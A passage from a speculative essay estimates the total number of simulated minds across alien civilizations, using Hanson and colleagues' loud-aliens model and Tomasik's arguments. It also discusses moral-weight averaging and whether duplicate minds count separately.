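Averaging over different possible weights gives different answers depending on the unit. Suppose someone thinks an insect is equally likely to count as much as a human or a millionth as much. If she measures in humans, an insect is worth about half a human on average. If she measures in insects, a human is worth about 500,000 insects on average, so an insect is worth two-millionths of a human. This is a form of the two-envelopes problem, which Tomasik raises for people who are morally uncertain whether simulated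 minds matter at all.

### Adding up the civilizations

These figures are for one civilization with one galaxy. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to estimate how many other civilizations there may be. It distinguishes quiet civilizations from loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control.

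Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared strangely early. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level, its chance of having done so rises as a power of the time available. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, on planets whose stars far outlast the Sun. To explain why humans are here so early, they propose that loud civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising in the regions they control. Anyone who evolves in an empty-looking universe must therefore do so before that happens.

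The model has three parameters. Earlier studies estimated from Earth's history that there were roughly 3 to 9 of these hard steps, and Hanson and colleagues consider values from 3 to 12 for the power in their model. They treat the present as a typical date for a loud civilization to begin, and they infer that such civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, since slower ones would probably be visible in our sky. They conclude that loud civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually hold between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies.

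Hanson and colleagues count about 7 × 10^7 galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.3 billion light-years). The observable universe has a volume of about 12,000 cubic gigaparsecs, so it would eventually contain between 30,000 and 9 million loud civilizations. Most of the galaxies are small, and they count the Milky Way as about 1,000 average ones. Each civilization would therefore have the resources of 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways, and together the civilizations would have the resources of nearly a billion.

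If every civilization spends the same share of its computation on modeling, the number of civilizations doesn't affect the total, which is about a billion times the figure for one galaxy. Tomasik's guess then gives about 3 × 10^41 minds at once. If the share is 1% and half of that modeling is sentient, the total is about 2 × 10^47.

The number of civilizations matters in the shared-estimate scenario because each one has to do its own research. Larger civilizations spend a smaller share of their computation on it, and the total number of minds grows as the square root of the number of civilizations. Nine million smaller civilizations would run about 10^27 minds in total, while 30,000 larger ones would run about 5 × 10^25.

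These totals may be too low. Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, which implies about 10^20 stars in the observable universe. Astronomers usually estimate at least 10^22, so correcting this could raise the totals up to a hundredfold.

The number of civilizations also depends strongly on how fast they expand. Halving the speed halves the typical distance between them, so eight times as many fit into the same space. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the empty sky is not evidence about speed if civilizations cause changes too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread without the galaxy-scale energy use that searches have failed to find. On this view, Hanson and colleagues' model limits the number of such civilizations more than their visibility. But a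 civilization that stayed hidden by using little energy would have far less computation than the galaxy assumed here, and probably fewer simulated minds.

If life arises much more rarely than the model assumes, humanity could be alone in the observable universe. But space may extend infinitely beyond it, in which case the total number of modeled minds could be infinite, and only numbers per civilization or per galaxy would be worth comparing.

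### Whether identical minds count separately

These totals count every run of a mind separately. Some people doubt that a second identical copy of a mind matters much. If they are right, and civilizations tend to run identical simulations, the totals could be millions of times too high.

Tomasik finds the view that duplicates add nothing intuitively wrong, and cites an argument by Bostrom against it. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever anyone does. If duplicates added nothing, nobody could cause pain or pleasure, because the same experience would exist anyway. The view could be limited to duplicates that are close together, but it is hard to see why distance should matter.

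Tomasik also doubts that there is a fact about what counts as a duplicate. When two people on opposite sides of the world run the same program on their laptops, the logic is the same, but the atoms and surroundings differ.

Exact duplicates would probably be rare. Tomasik expects different civilizations' simulations to vary in many small details, such as whether one neuron fires at a given moment. A single civilization would gain nothing from repeating a simulation exactly, except a check for errors. Exact duplicates would be common only if civilizations chose the same program and starting conditions, perhaps because both were the simplest available.

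A person who discounts duplicates might also discount near-copies, which would be far more common. Tomasik objects that this would make it less bad for identical twins who have led very similar lives to suffer the same horrible death than for two very different people to suffer similarly horrible deaths. He concedes that some philosophers would accept this conclusion.

Tallinn's tree search raises a different counting problem. If 1,024 simulated histories share their first decade and then diverge, the people in that decade live through it only once. Multiplying the number of histories by the number of people in each would count them 1,024 times. The formula Rsm/k counts them once because it starts from the operations the civilization performs.
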